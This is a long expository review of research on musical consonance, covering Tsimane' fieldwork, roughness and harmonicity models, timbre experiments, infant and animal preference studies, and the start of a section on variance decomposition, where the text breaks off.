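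However, the contrast between the singers' quick reactions and their stated opinions is weaker than it first appears. On a scale from 1 to 7, the singers gave the rough interval an average of 3.5 and the fifth 5.7, while Western non-musicians gave them 3.4 and 5.2. The singers rated both intervals higher, perhaps because they enjoyed the sound of a women's choir, and the gap between their two ratings was, if anything, slightly larger. Even people who sing rough intervals for pleasure preferred the fifth when they heard the two in isolation. The Tsimane' have not done the reaction-time task. It would be worth trying with them, because they have had less opportunity than any of these four groups to learn the quick reaction from Western music.

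The Tsimane' disliked rough electronic tones, which they had never heard before. This counts against the objection that people may be indifferent to any chord if they have never heard chords. And if people must hear harmony before they can prefer consonant harmony, then the preference depends on musical experience, as McDermott's team concluded. Armitage and colleagues also object that the 2016 study left out the most dissonant chords, and that the Tsimane' did rate the minor and major second lower when both tones reached the same ear. Both points are correct, and the Pakistani results suggest that the Tsimane' would have rated a cluster poorly too. But that would only be further evidence that they dislike roughness, which nobody disputes, and would not explain why they don't mind a tritone.

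With 31 people, the fusion study could have missed a small preference. Its reported statistics imply that the Tsimane' preference for consonant synthetic intervals has a Cohen's d between about −0.3 and 0.5, while the Boston preference is at least 0.8. The two groups therefore differ, but the Tsimane' could still have a preference a third as strong as Boston's. For the less integrated villagers, McPherson-McNato and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The interval ratings were about four times as likely if there was no preference as if there was one, which is moderate evidence for no preference. For chords the figure was only about 1.6, which is very weak evidence. The case for indifference rests mostly on the number of experiments that failed to find a preference. They used sung and synthetic chords, triads and song harmonies, in different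 villages and different years. All of them could have missed a very weak preference, but not one close in strength to the Western preference.

Researchers disagree about whether the preference for consonance is innate. The 2016 paper called this unlikely, and McDermott told MIT that the study suggests "the preference is not innate". In *The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance*, Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues (2017) said they had refuted the idea that the biology of hearing places little constraint on consonance, citing evidence from other cultures, child development and animals. Later fieldwork weakened the cross-cultural part of their case by finding shared responses to roughness and fusion but no shared liking for consonance, so the case now depends on the evidence from infants and animals.

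A commentary titled *Music perception* argues more narrowly that five populations are a small sample for inferring causes, and that a trait can be innate without being completely universal. One society without the preference is enough to show that not everyone has it, but five groups that differ in dozens of ways are too few to show that exposure to harmony is the cause. The index of global integration was meant to fix this problem but has only partly succeeded.

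The critics are right on the second point. A preference can vary with exposure and still have a shared biological basis, as Popescu, Neuser and colleagues (2019) also note in *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise*. An innate bias might have no effect until a person hears some harmony, and then make consonance easier to learn to like than dissonance. McDermott's team similarly wrote that biology might make some aesthetic contrasts easier to acquire than others. The Tsimane' data can't rule this out, because the harmony now reaching the villages by radio and in church is mostly consonant. A fair test would play equal amounts of consonant and dissonant harmony to people who have never heard harmony, and see whether they come to like one faster.

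## Experiments that change the sounds

On ordinary instruments, smooth intervals are nearly always harmonic and familiar too. Researchers can separate these properties by studying listeners who have not learned Western harmony, as in Bolivia, or by changing the notes instead of the listeners. With a synthesiser, they can shift, weaken or delete a note's harmonics and still play the same interval. The interval stays about as familiar, but its roughness and harmonicity change, often by different amounts. McBride considers this one of the more promising ways forward, partly because it is much easier to do on a large scale than fieldwork.

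The method depends on turning the accounts into formulas, because nobody can tell by intuition what each one predicts for a sound that no instrument makes.

### Two ways to score a chord

Roughness models in their modern form go back to Reinier Plomp and Willem Levelt. In 1965 they had people rate pairs of pure tones, then estimated the dissonance of richer sounds by adding up the contributions of neighbouring harmonics. William Hutchinson and Leon Knopoff extended the sum to all pairs of harmonics in 1978. When Harrison and Pearce compared 20 models of consonance on the same set of ratings, this one did best:

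$$\text{roughness}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_iA_j\,D(x_{ij})}{\sum_k A_k^2},\qquad D(x)=\left(4x\,e^{1-4x}\right)^2,\qquad x_{ij}=\frac{|f_i-f_j|}{1.72\left(\frac{f_i+f_j}{2}\right)^{0.65}}$$

Here $f$ and $A$ are the frequency and amplitude of each harmonic, and $x$ is the distance between two harmonics measured in critical bandwidths. The dissonance $D$ is zero when two harmonics coincide, reaches its maximum of 1 when they are a quarter of a critical bandwidth apart, and falls towards zero as they move further apart.

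We can return to the tritone and the fifth above 200 Hz, with three equally strong harmonics in each note. The tritone has a harmonic at 566 Hz, 34 Hz below the lower note's harmonic at 600 Hz. The formula gives a critical bandwidth of 108 Hz at that frequency, so the gap is 0.31 bandwidths and $D$ is 0.94. The other pairs of harmonics add almost nothing, and the sum is about 0.95. In the fifth, the two harmonics at 600 Hz coincide and contribute zero, and the sum is less than 0.01.

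A harmonicity model compares a chord with a single harmonic series. Gill and Purves use a simple version for two-note chords. They find the highest note that has both notes as harmonics, then calculate the share of its harmonics that the chord contains. For a frequency ratio of $a:b$ in lowest terms, the share is $(a+b-1)/ab$. The fifth (3:2) contains four of every six harmonics, or 67%. The tritone (45:32) contains 76 of every 1,440, or about 5%.

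This version fails as soon as the tuning is slightly off. An octave stretched by a thousandth of a percent sounds the same as an exact one, but its ratio is 200,002:100,000 and its score is practically zero. Harrison and Pearce's own model avoids the problem by blurring each harmonic a little. It then slides a template of an ideal harmonic series across all the possible pitches and measures how well the chord matches the template at each one. If $q_p$ is the share of the total match that falls at pitch $p$, and there are $n$ pitches, then

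$$\text{harmonicity}=\sum_p q_p\log_2(n\,q_p)$$

The result is zero if the chord matches every pitch equally well, and rises as one pitch stands out more. The model also treats notes an octave apart as the same note. McBride doubts that everyone hears them that way. The Tsimane' don't shift melodies by octaves when they sing, which supports this doubt.

### Stretched tones and gongs

*Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms* (Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) compared both formulas with 235,440 judgements from online participants in the United States and a small group in South Korea, collected in 23 experiments across five studies. The first study used ordinary tones, the next three changed the frequencies, strengths and number of the harmonics, and the fifth used three-note chords instead of two-note chords.

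Most earlier researchers had tested only the intervals on a piano. Marjieh and colleagues drew intervals at random from anywhere between 0 and 15 semitones, such as 4.87, and asked listeners to rate how pleasant each was on a scale from 1 to 7. With ordinary harmonic tones, the average ratings of 198 Americans formed a curve with eight peaks. These lay on average 0.05 semitones from the nearest piano interval, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. The curve describes the group much better than any one person. Two random halves of the data gave similar group curves (a correlation of 0.87), but the same check on individual listeners gave a median correlation of only 0.39.

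The researchers then stretched the tones. In a harmonic tone, the second component has twice the frequency of the first, and the fourth has twice the frequency of the second. In the stretched tones they replaced this factor of 2 with 2.1, so a 200 Hz note had components at 200, 420, 648 and 882 Hz. If a second stretched note is played exactly an octave higher, its components at 400 and 840 Hz lie close to the first note's components at 420 and 882 Hz and beat against them. If the second note is played at 420 Hz instead, its first two components coincide with those at 420 and 882 Hz. The roughness model therefore predicts that listeners will prefer an octave that is too wide, about 12.84 semitones instead of 12. The harmonicity model predicts that ratings will hardly change with the distance between the notes, because inharmonic notes can't combine into a harmonic chord at any distance. Familiarity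 wouldn't explain a preference for the wide octave either, since musicians hardly ever play one.

Listeners preferred the wide octave, with the peak moving to 12.78 semitones from 12.04 for ordinary tones. With compressed tones (factor 1.9), the preferred intervals shrank. These shifts are the study's best evidence for the role of roughness, and they also show that listeners don't simply prefer familiar intervals.

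A different method gave the same result with three-note chords. One person used a slider to adjust one of a chord's two intervals, making the chord as pleasant as possible, and the next person adjusted the other. This usually continued for 40 rounds. The chords clustered where the outer notes were 12.80 semitones apart for stretched tones and 11.20 for compressed ones. The tones' components line up exactly at 12.84 and 11.11, so both results are slightly closer to the ordinary 12-semitone octave. Harmonicity or habit could have pulled them that way, or the difference could be an artefact of how the researchers smoothed the data.

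Some real instruments are inharmonic too. The gamelan orchestras of Java include the bonang, a set of small gongs. William Sethares has proposed that the five-note slendro scale suits the sound of a bonang played together with a voice or another harmonic instrument. Marjieh and colleagues tested this with 170 Americans, using a synthetic bonang tone above an ordinary harmonic tone. The bonang tone had components at 1, 1.52, 3.46 and 3.92 times its lowest frequency. The usual peaks at the major third and the fifth disappeared. The remaining peaks were at 2.6, 4.8 and 12.0 semitones, while slendro, treated as five equal steps, has notes at 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12.0.

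The participants presumably knew little or no gamelan music, so they can't have learned these preferences from it. But the preferences match the slendro scale only partly, since two of its five notes have no peak in the ratings. A peak at the octave is also weak evidence for any particular scale, because so many scales contain an octave. Harrison and Pearce had earlier counted gamelan tuning as evidence for roughness, since harmonicity didn't obviously explain it. In this experiment both models predicted all three peaks, but the harmonicity model also predicted peaks at the two slendro notes where the ratings had none. The result therefore supports the idea that instruments influence scales more than it supports either explanation of why they do. It also can't show whether the instruments or the scale came first in Java, because gong makers could have shaped their instruments to suit a scale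 they already liked.

### Fainter and missing harmonics

The third study varied how quickly the harmonics get fainter as they rise, from no loss to 15 decibels for each doubling of frequency. Two notes several semitones apart are rough mainly because of their upper harmonics. If those are faint, the roughness model predicts that all intervals between about four and ten semitones will sound similarly pleasant. The 322 listeners liked the sounds more overall when the upper harmonics were faint, but they still distinguished between intervals just as sharply. This favours harmonicity, which depends mostly on the ratio between the two notes' frequencies.

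The overall liking for fainter harmonics fits either account, and may also have a separate cause. *Acoustic estimation of voice roughness* (Anikin, 2025) mentions evidence that sharpness, the quality of sounds with a lot of high-frequency energy, reduces the consonance of intervals, though not as much as roughness does.

Marjieh and colleagues found that they could keep roughness as part of the explanation by changing how the formula weights faint harmonics. In the original formula, two harmonics at a tenth of full strength count for a hundredth as much as two at full strength. In the revised version, they count for about four hundredths as much. The revised formula fits the result, but the researchers chose it after seeing that result.

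This choice affects how to interpret the fieldwork. McDermott's team thought the Tsimane' tolerate a tritone because musical chords are not very rough, and the chords the team played had faint upper harmonics. If faint harmonics add more roughness than the original formula predicts, those chords were rougher than they seemed, which weakens the team's explanation. If Western listeners still rate chords differently when the upper harmonics are faint because of harmonicity, the explanation stands, because the Tsimane' villagers in that study had no preference for harmonicity.

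The fourth study removed some or all of the harmonics from each note. With five equally strong harmonics, the ratings had seven reliable peaks. Deleting the third harmonic removed the peak at the minor third, as the harmonicity model predicted and the roughness model did not. With pure tones, only the fifth and the octave still had peaks. The roughness model predicts no peaks for pure tones, because two frequencies that far apart do not beat. Something else makes a pure-tone fifth pleasant to Americans. It may be harmonicity, or it may be familiarity, since a listener can recognise a fifth without its harmonics. Neither model predicted that the peak at the perfect fourth would vanish as well.

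Another 1,341 participants rated very small changes in tuning, within a quarter of a semitone of the octave, the major third and the major sixth. Di Stefano and colleagues cite earlier tuning studies in which small departures from exact ratios made no difference to consonance, but in this experiment they made the sound more pleasant. Ratings for the octave peaked at 11.94 and 12.08 semitones and dipped at the exact ratio between them. Above middle C, mistunings of that size produce about two beats a second. When the researchers used pure tones, which have no upper harmonics to beat, the double peak disappeared. Listeners apparently enjoy slow beats, perhaps because they make the sound richer. Roughness models had treated all beating as unpleasant, so Marjieh and colleagues added a preference for slow beats to their model.

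The researchers conclude that neither roughness nor harmonicity is enough alone, and combine the two with weights of −1 for roughness and +0.84 for harmonicity. The evidence against a single cause is strong, because the harmonicity model fails on the stretched tones and the roughness model fails on the pure fifth. The evidence for the combined formula is weaker. The researchers tuned its settings on the same two-note experiments it explains, and even then its peaks overlapped only moderately with those in the ratings (0.47, where 1 is a complete match). The three-note chords are a fairer test, because the researchers left them out of the tuning.

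### Adding familiarity

The combined formula has no term for culture. Harrison and Pearce had included one in an earlier model, which they fitted to ratings of 298 chords of two, three and four notes. Thirty people rated the chords, half of them students at a music conservatory in Singapore and half people in Vienna with little musical training. Harrison and Pearce estimated how familiar each chord was by counting how often it occurred in 739 songs from the American charts between 1958 and 1991.

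After allowing for the number of notes in a chord, roughness had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and harmonicity and familiarity each had a correlation of 0.72. A model that combined all three with the number of notes reached 0.88, and each of the three improved the prediction when the others were already included. The model did about as well on an older set of two-note ratings (0.87). On a set of 15 larger chords, its correlation was only 0.63, but this rose to 0.97 when Harrison and Pearce removed the number of notes. They think that term had reflected the order of chords in the original experiment, where people heard all the two-note chords together, then all the three-note chords, and so on.

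The comparison also showed that results depend heavily on the choice of formula. One widely used software measure of harmonicity had a correlation of just 0.18 with the ratings. Lahdelma and Eerola used that measure in 2016 when they concluded that harmonicity contributes little to consonance. A better measure might have led them to the opposite conclusion.

Familiarity is the least certain of the three predictors, as Harrison and Pearce acknowledge. Composers may use a chord often because it sounds good for some acoustic reason that the other two formulas miss. Chord counts would then reflect that reason as well as exposure. This is plausible because, in their analysis of classical, jazz and popular music, roughness accounted for about 20 to 50% of the variation in how often different chords occur, and the chords people hear most tend to be the smoother ones.

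### Is harmonicity really familiarity?

Lahdelma and colleagues argue the reverse, that harmonicity formulas succeed because they happen to identify the chords Western listeners know. They found that checking whether a chord belongs to the major scale predicts ratings equally well. They also point out that musicians respond more strongly than non-musicians to harmonicity in unfamiliar chords, but not to roughness. Musical training would obviously strengthen knowledge of Western harmony, but it is odd that it would strengthen a liking for harmonicity if that liking came directly from hearing.

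They also cite people with amusia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising musical tones, who dislike roughness as much as other people do but don't prefer harmonic sounds. This evidence is weaker because, according to Harrison and Pearce, the people with amusia in that experiment could not detect harmonicity, and people are unlikely to prefer a property they can't hear.

Daniel Bowling, who defends a biological account, has replied by asking why these intervals became common if people like them only because they are common. Lahdelma and colleagues answer that harmonicity probably shaped Western music through fusion, without making the intervals pleasant in themselves. Both sides accept that harmonicity influenced the music, but they disagree about whether it still affects the listener directly or only through the music it helped to shape.

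Experiments with unfamiliar scales have not yet settled whether the preference for harmonic chords depends on familiarity. The Bohlen–Pierce scale divides a 3:1 frequency ratio into 13 steps, where a piano divides a 2:1 ratio into 12, so many of its chords are new to Western listeners. One team found that people rated the more harmonic of these chords as more pleasant, but another found no significant relation between harmonicity and pleasantness across all the intervals and three-note chords it tested. Listeners also tolerate mistunings of between one-fifth and almost one-half of a semitone, so they may hear some of the new intervals as familiar ones slightly out of tune.

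Deleting harmonics provides a better test. A minor third belongs to the major scale with or without its third harmonic. Yet the peak at the minor third disappeared when that harmonic was removed, as the harmonicity model predicted. Knowledge of scales alone can't explain this. Familiarity could still explain it if people know intervals as real instruments play them and recognise them less easily in strange tones. That is reasonable, but it makes familiarity depend on acoustic details, which were supposed to be the alternative explanation.

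McBride adds that the objection applies to roughness too, since roughness and harmonicity formulas give similar results for most ordinary chords. Unusual timbres only partly separate the two. In one study McBride describes, listeners preferred a minor third to a major third when they heard them on carillon bells, the reverse of the usual preference, as a roughness model had predicted. But a harmonicity model has also predicted many of the new findings from altered timbres, so McBride thinks these findings can't yet show which property causes the preferences.

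### How sound is the roughness formula?

McBride supports research on roughness but strongly criticises its models. One criticism is that roughness is defined circularly, and that the models share this problem because their curve $D$ comes from ratings of how consonant pairs of pure tones sounded. But it isn't circular to use that curve to predict that listeners will prefer a 12.8-semitone octave when the tones are stretched, because that prediction could easily have failed. McBride accepts that such a model can work even if "roughness" is only a name for the unpleasantness that fast beating causes.

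The models also rely on old data from few listeners. Each point on Plomp and Levelt's 1965 curve is the median rating of about ten people. The expression for critical bandwidth in the formula above is based on measurements from the 1890s, one set from a single listener and another from 12. Plomp published newer measurements from 20 people in 1968, but the models continued to use the old ones. Some later researchers mistook curves calculated from an earlier model for measurements of listeners and tested their own models against them.

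Another risk is overfitting, where a model has so many adjustable settings that it matches the quirks of one set of data and fails on the next. Hutchinson and Knopoff's model has four such settings, while some later models have more than ten. A detailed model built to predict the roughness of engine noise had a correlation of only 0.17 with ratings of chords. Harrison and Pearce also noticed that roughness models have mostly become worse at predicting consonance since 1978 as they have represented the ear more realistically. They suggest a different reason, which is that the newer models focus on beating and miss how nearby tones mask each other. Marjieh and colleagues' revised roughness formula has three additional settings, so it needs testing on new sounds before anyone relies on it.

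The models also add up the dissonance of each pair of harmonics, and McBride finds little evidence that the ear does so. Finally, they are built around a typical listener, who may not exist. In one experiment with pulsing tones, some people's dislike peaked at around 40 pulses a second, while other people's dislike kept growing up to 250.

These faults make the exact numbers doubtful, including the 0.94 calculated earlier for the tritone. They affect the main result less, because the stretched octave depends on where the components coincide, which follows from arithmetic. Any curve that is low at zero and high a little further out would put the peak in nearly the same place.

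### The listeners behind the curves

Almost everyone in these experiments lived in the United States. The 68 people in the South Korean group heard ordinary, stretched and compressed tones, and their preferred intervals shifted as the Americans' did. Marjieh and colleagues call this initial evidence that the effect crosses cultures, and note that most of the Koreans will have had some exposure to Western music.

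Using unfamiliar sounds doesn't rule out learned preferences. An American who has never heard a stretched tone has still heard a lifetime of music in which smooth chords mark points of rest, and could have learned from it to prefer smoothness in any sound. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that Western music may encourage both the dislike of roughness and the liking for slow beats. Their experiments can identify which acoustic properties these listeners respond to, but they can't show that people elsewhere respond to the same ones, or that the response is unlearned.

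To test whether roughness alone can produce a preference, researchers would have to take the altered tones to people like the Tsimane', who dislike roughness but have heard little harmony. The most useful version would make the upper harmonics loud, unlike the faint ones in the Bolivian experiments. If roughness is enough, these listeners should prefer a fifth to a tritone, and with stretched tones they should prefer an octave that is too wide to an exact one. If they remain indifferent, learning probably contributes more to the American curves than the formulas suggest.

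## Infants and other animals

Infants have heard far less music than the American adults who rated the altered tones, and researchers can raise animals that have heard none. A preference that appears before a listener could have learned it from music may be innate.

Even two-month-old infants have already heard music, and they had some hearing in the womb. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Chicks Like Consonant Music*, give this as a reason to study chicks, whose surroundings researchers can control from the egg onward. Toro and Crespo-Bojorque, in *Consonance Processing in the Absence of Relevant Experience*, add that animals don't make music, so any bias they have presumably comes from hearing in general. Neither infants nor birds can rate a chord, so researchers have to infer liking from what the subjects look at or approach.

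### Looking at the loudspeaker

The best-known infant study appeared in *Nature* in 1996. Marcel Zentner of the University of Geneva and Jerome Kagan of Harvard tested 32 four-month-olds from white, middle-class families, according to Bower's *Infants tune up to music's core qualities* (1996). Each baby lay back in a seat near a loudspeaker with a bull's-eye on it and heard 35-second passages from two European folk songs that they had not heard at home. Each song had two versions that differed only in their intervals. The consonant version moved in parallel thirds and the dissonant one in parallel minor seconds, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tiny Music Critics*.

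The babies looked at the speaker longer, moved less and fussed less during the consonant versions. Eight turned away or whined only during the dissonant versions, and none did so only during the consonant ones. Kagan told Harvard Magazine that the preference appeared to be innate and that composers of dissonant music were "fighting biology".

Laurel Trainor's laboratory at McMaster University got similar results at other ages. In *The development of evaluative responses to music* (1998), Trainor and Heinmiller found that six-month-olds looked longer to hear consonant intervals than dissonant ones, and longer for a Mozart minuet than for a version full of dissonant intervals. In *Preference for Sensory Consonance in 2- and 4-Month-Old Infants* (2002), Trainor, Tsang and Cheung found the same preference for consonant intervals in younger babies. These babies also struggled to regain interest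 after a run of dissonant trials. The researchers suggested that the preference may come from the structure of the inner ear and the way the auditory nerve fires, since babies this young don't yet know any musical scale.

In these experiments "preference" mostly means that babies looked longer towards the source of one sound. A baby may do this because it enjoys the sound, recognises it or finds it easier to follow. Babies do find some intervals easier to follow. Schellenberg and Trehub (1996), in *Natural Musical Intervals*, made small changes to pairs of pure tones and found that infants noticed them only when the tones had simple frequency ratios. This was true of nine-month-olds who heard the tones together and of six-month-olds who heard them one after the other. Like the Tsimane' fusion results, this shows that listeners can be sensitive to simple ratios, which doesn't require enjoying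 them. *Development of tonality and consonance categorization ability and preferences*, a study of four- to six-year-olds, notes that researchers have sometimes called easier processing a preference.

Sandra Trehub later became one of the main critics of the looking-time evidence. In 2014 she and Judy Plantinga repeated several of the earlier experiments and, as Harrison and Pearce report, did not get the same results. When they played six-month-olds a short stretch of consonant or dissonant music before the test, the babies paid more attention to whichever kind they had just heard. If a short exposure can do that, a baby who looks longer during parallel thirds may simply be used to the music the family plays.

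This makes longer looking poor evidence of liking, though infants could still have a weak bias of their own that a few minutes of music can override. The whining and turning away that Zentner and Kagan saw are harder to explain by familiarity, and they are the strongest part of their evidence.

The babies may, however, have been reacting to roughness. Wagner, Bowling and Hoeschele (2020), in *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars*, rebuilt the two melodies with notes between 175 and 554 Hz. Two notes a semitone apart in that range beat about 10 to 31 times a second, and their second harmonics beat twice as fast. The dissonant versions were therefore rough nearly throughout, like the altered recordings in Cameroon. Babies who disliked roughness but were otherwise indifferent to consonance, like the Tsimane' adults, would have behaved the same way. Playing fifths and tritones with faint upper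 harmonics would better test whether babies like consonance itself.

Kagan hoped to repeat the study in China and India, where dissonant music is common, and expected the same result. That would have been worth doing, although babies there also hear plenty of Western chords. There seems to be no published study of infants from a community without harmony. A test in the more remote Tsimane' villages would be especially useful. If babies there preferred fifths to tritones and their parents did not, that would mean experience removes the preference instead of creating it.

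### Newborns and schoolchildren

Newborns have had less time to learn preferences than older infants. In 2006 Nobuo Masataka reported that newborns favoured consonant music even when their parents were deaf and had presumably sung and played less music during the pregnancy. This study also used looking as its measure, so the same doubts apply, and a deaf mother's unborn child can still hear other people and their music.

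Brain recordings avoid the problem of interpreting a gaze. For *This sounds important*, published in June 2026, researchers in Turin recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 newborns, on average 40 hours old. The babies heard a stream of fifths or a stream of tritones, one very short sound each second. The sounds stayed at one pitch for a while and then jumped to another, which produces a measurable brain response within about half a second. The response's voltage was negative for fifths, as it usually is in adults, and positive for tritones.

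The Turin researchers think that the negative response is the more mature one and that newborns may give priority to sounds resembling voices. The experiment is good evidence that newborns' brains respond differently to these two intervals. Because it used only one interval of each kind, it is weaker evidence that the difference concerns consonance in general, and it didn't measure liking. The evidence linking the response to liking comes from adults, who tend to prefer sounds that produce a larger response. In an earlier adult study with the same method, one participant in five responded more strongly to dissonant sounds and preferred them. The researchers suspect that those people acquired the preference through experience.

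Children can say what they like by the age of six. In *Development of consonance preferences in Western listeners*, Weiss, Cirelli and colleagues (2019) asked children aged six to ten and adults to rate two-note chords. The preference for consonance grew with age. Changes in how much people liked harmonicity predicted this growth, but their ratings of beating sounds did not. A second study added ten-year-olds and adults with musical training. Older and better-trained listeners liked consonance and harmonicity more, but neither age nor training was related to ratings of beating.

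The same division appeared in Bolivia, where the Tsimane' shared only the dislike of roughness, the response that didn't change with experience in the Western sample. The children's ratings are better evidence about liking than anything in the infant studies, because the children reported what they liked. The ratings don't fully establish that the preference for harmonicity is learned. Some traits develop with age without learning, as adult teeth do, and children who already enjoy consonance may be more likely to take music lessons. But it would be quite a coincidence if maturation and self-selection both affected the preference for harmonicity and neither affected the dislike of beating.

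### Animals in the laboratory

Many animals can tell consonant chords from dissonant ones. Java sparrows and Japanese macaques learned to do so in training and then did the same with new sounds. Toro and Crespo-Bojorque trained rats to press a lever for food after octaves, fourths and fifths but not after tritones, minor seconds and minor ninths. The rats learned this, but responded equally to new consonant and dissonant chords in other octaves, which people easily told apart. The rats also learned to tell two sets of dissonant chords apart, so they had probably memorised the particular sounds.

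In another experiment, people and rats had to recognise the pattern of a sequence, such as two identical chords followed by a different one. People did better when the chords were consonant, but rats did equally well with consonant and dissonant chords. Toro and Crespo-Bojorque suggest that rats may lack the necessary experience of harmonic sounds, from music or from their own calls.

None of this shows what an animal likes. McBride counts only eight preference studies, each with between one and 81 animals, and nobody has replicated any of them. The table gives the results for the species reviewers discuss most, along with results from a later study of cockatiels.

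| Animal | Sounds | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly hatched chicks | Melodies | Which of two identical objects they approached | Preferred consonance |
| One infant chimpanzee | Melodies | How long it kept each version playing | Preferred consonance |
| Cotton-top tamarins | Separate chords | Time in each arm of a maze | No preference |
| Campbell's monkeys | Separate chords | Side of a room they approached | No preference |
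| Budgerigars | Melodies, then chords made from budgerigar calls | Time on each perch | No preference |
| Mice | Two-note chords | Time in a chamber | No preference |
| Two cockatiels | Music | Choices on a touchscreen | No preference |

The chicks are the best evidence for an innate preference. Chiandetti and Vallortigara hatched them from eggs kept in acoustic isolation, so the chicks could not have learned the preference from music. A chick follows the first suitable object it sees as if it were its mother, and these chicks tended to approach the object that came with consonant music. Chiandetti and Vallortigara think the chicks may have taken consonance as a sign of their mother, since hens make harmonic sounds. But the chicks heard the same melodies as Zentner and Kagan's babies, so they too may have been avoiding roughness. The chimpanzee is weaker evidence, because humans raised it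 and it may well have heard music.

Toro and Crespo-Bojorque suggest that animals might prefer consonance only in whole melodies. Both positive results came from melodies, but also from very young animals. Wagner and colleagues helped separate these explanations by playing 12 adult budgerigars the melodies the chicks had heard. Each bird could land on a perch with consonant music, one with dissonant music or a silent one. On average they spent 89 minutes with the consonant music, 99 with the dissonant and 127 in silence, differences that chance could easily produce. So melodies alone are not enough to produce the preference, at least in this species. Age could still matter, as could whether a bird is looking for its mother or choosing a perch.

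Budgerigars were a sensible species to test because they learn their calls from one another, so an attraction to harmonic sounds could help them find something to imitate. Daniel Bowling, one of the three researchers, has argued that human voices are the basis of consonance, so he had no obvious reason to hope for a negative result. In the second experiment, which used chords made from budgerigar calls, the birds mostly chose silence, so any preference between the chords was hard to detect. The chords may have sounded strange or drowned out the recording of their own flock that played in the background. *Do Cockatiels Choose Their Favourite Tunes* was even less informative, because one of its two birds seemed to prefer the left side of the screen and the other a green cross, whatever music went with them.

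Wagner and colleagues also tested people in the same way, which few others have done. Twenty adults, one at a time, spent five minutes wandering through a room with consonant music on one side of a partition and dissonant music on the other, then rated both. Women spent an average of 2 minutes 55 seconds with the consonant music and 1 minute 44 seconds with the dissonant. Men divided their time almost equally, but like the women, they rated the consonant music as more pleasing. They also rated the dissonant music as more interesting, and the more interesting a man found it relative to the consonant music, the longer he tended to stay with it.

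If the researchers had seen only the men's movements, they would have wrongly concluded that men don't like consonance more than dissonance. Researchers could make the same mistake with tamarins and budgerigars. The analysis included fewer than ten people of each sex, so the difference between men and women may not replicate. The researchers excluded two people who never left the consonant side, because they couldn't compare how long those people spent with each kind of music. If those two stayed because they liked what they heard, excluding them made the preference look weaker.

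The most surprising result comes from an experiment on mice by Postal and colleagues, which McBride describes. The 39 mice heard a sound or silence whenever they entered a chamber to drink. Octaves, fifths, tritones and major sevenths all made them leave sooner than silence did, by about the same amount. The researchers then played tones and noise that pulsed between 2 and 140 times a second. The mice still preferred silence, but among the sounds they favoured those with 15 to 70 pulses a second, close to the range people find most unpleasant.

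If animals evolved to dislike roughness because it occurs in alarm calls, mice should dislike about the same pulse rates as other animals that hear those calls. The result counts against that idea and is easier to reconcile with an explanation based on the ear. At the pitch of these tones, a mouse's critical bandwidth is about 3,000 Hz, compared with about 500 Hz in people. Roughness peaks for people when the pulse rate is about a quarter of the bandwidth, which for a mouse would be about 750 pulses a second. Even 140 pulses a second would then be slow for a mouse, and American listeners also enjoyed slow beats. McBride offers this explanation only as speculation, and nobody has yet tested mice at the faster rates.

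### What people like in animal calls

In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested people on animal sounds rather than animals on human music. They collected 110 pairs of sounds from earlier experiments on 16 species of frogs, birds, insects and mammals, where the animals were known to prefer one sound in each pair. Female túngara frogs, for example, choose a call with an extra flourish over a plain one about 84% of the time. The researchers played the pairs online to 4,196 people around the world and asked which sound they liked more, collecting 48,567 answers.

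Guessing would produce 50% agreement with the animals.

| Pairs included | Agreement between people and animals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0% | 0.05 |
| Animals' own preference at least 2:1 | 56.4% | 0.02 |
| Animals' own preference at least 3:1 | 59.5% | Below 0.01 |

People agreed more with the animals when the animals' preference was stronger, as one would expect if the agreement is real. They also answered 51 milliseconds faster on average when they chose the sound the animals preferred. James and colleagues conclude that the results confirm Darwin's hunch that some animals "have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as we have".

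"Nearly the same" greatly overstates these results. If people shared the animals' preference on some trials and guessed on the rest, they would need to share it on about 13% of trials to reach 56.4% agreement. The figure would be 8% for all pairs and 19% for the strongest animal preferences. The agreement is probably not due to chance, but it is weak, and James and colleagues call the main effect "relatively subtle".

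Some of the disagreement is noise, because people who heard the same pair twice chose the same sound only 63% of the time. They would be about that consistent if they chose their preferred sound in each pair 75% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). If people's preferences always matched the animals', agreement would then be about 75%. Actual agreement was much lower, so people must often have preferred the other sound or had no preference.

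The details also suggest a collection of small biases. Like frogs, people preferred lower-pitched calls. Like several species, they preferred calls with added trills and clicks, and like crickets, they preferred an older type of chirp to a recently evolved purr. People and animals did not reliably agree about sounds that differed in speed or in the social setting where the animal made them. None of the 12 acoustic features measured, including roughness, predicted the choices of both people and animals across all the pairs. Birdwatchers and musicians agreed with the animals no more than other people did. People who spent more time listening to music agreed slightly more, perhaps because they listen more attentively.

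A young male zebra finch normally learns its song from an older male. Finches prefer songs learned this way to those of males that grew up without a tutor, but people preferred the untutored songs. A finch may judge a song partly by how well it matches the songs of its own species, which most people don't know.

James and colleagues didn't test consonance. In the one relevant experiment on a species in their sample, reported by Wagner and colleagues, changing the frequency ratios in túngara frog calls to make them consonant or dissonant had no effect on which calls females chose. But even a bias too weak to detect in any one listener could matter over many generations, through the feedback loop between liking and use that McBride describes.

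## Worldwide samples of listeners and songs

The field experiments compared a few hundred people from a handful of places, which was enough to find exceptions but not to show how much responses to music vary worldwide. Online experiments can reach listeners in nearly every country, and archives hold recordings from many societies that no psychologist has tested. Researchers need a way to summarise the differences between so many groups, and the usual summary can hide exceptions like those the fieldwork found.

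### Dividing up the differences

Suppose thousands of people in many countries each rate a few songs. Some of the differences among their ratings come from the songs, some from the people and some from the countries they live in. Variance decomposition is a statistical method for estimating how much each contributes, and researchers apply it to ratings of anything from songs to smells. In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a sum:

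$$y_{ijk}=\mu+S_i+P_j+C_k+e_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that person $j$ from country $k$ gives song $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. $S_i$ is how far above or below average that song tends to score. $P_j$ is how far the person's ratings tend to lie above or below those of their compatriots, and $C_k$ is how far the country's ratings lie above or below the world's. The residual $e_{ijk}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, including chance. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

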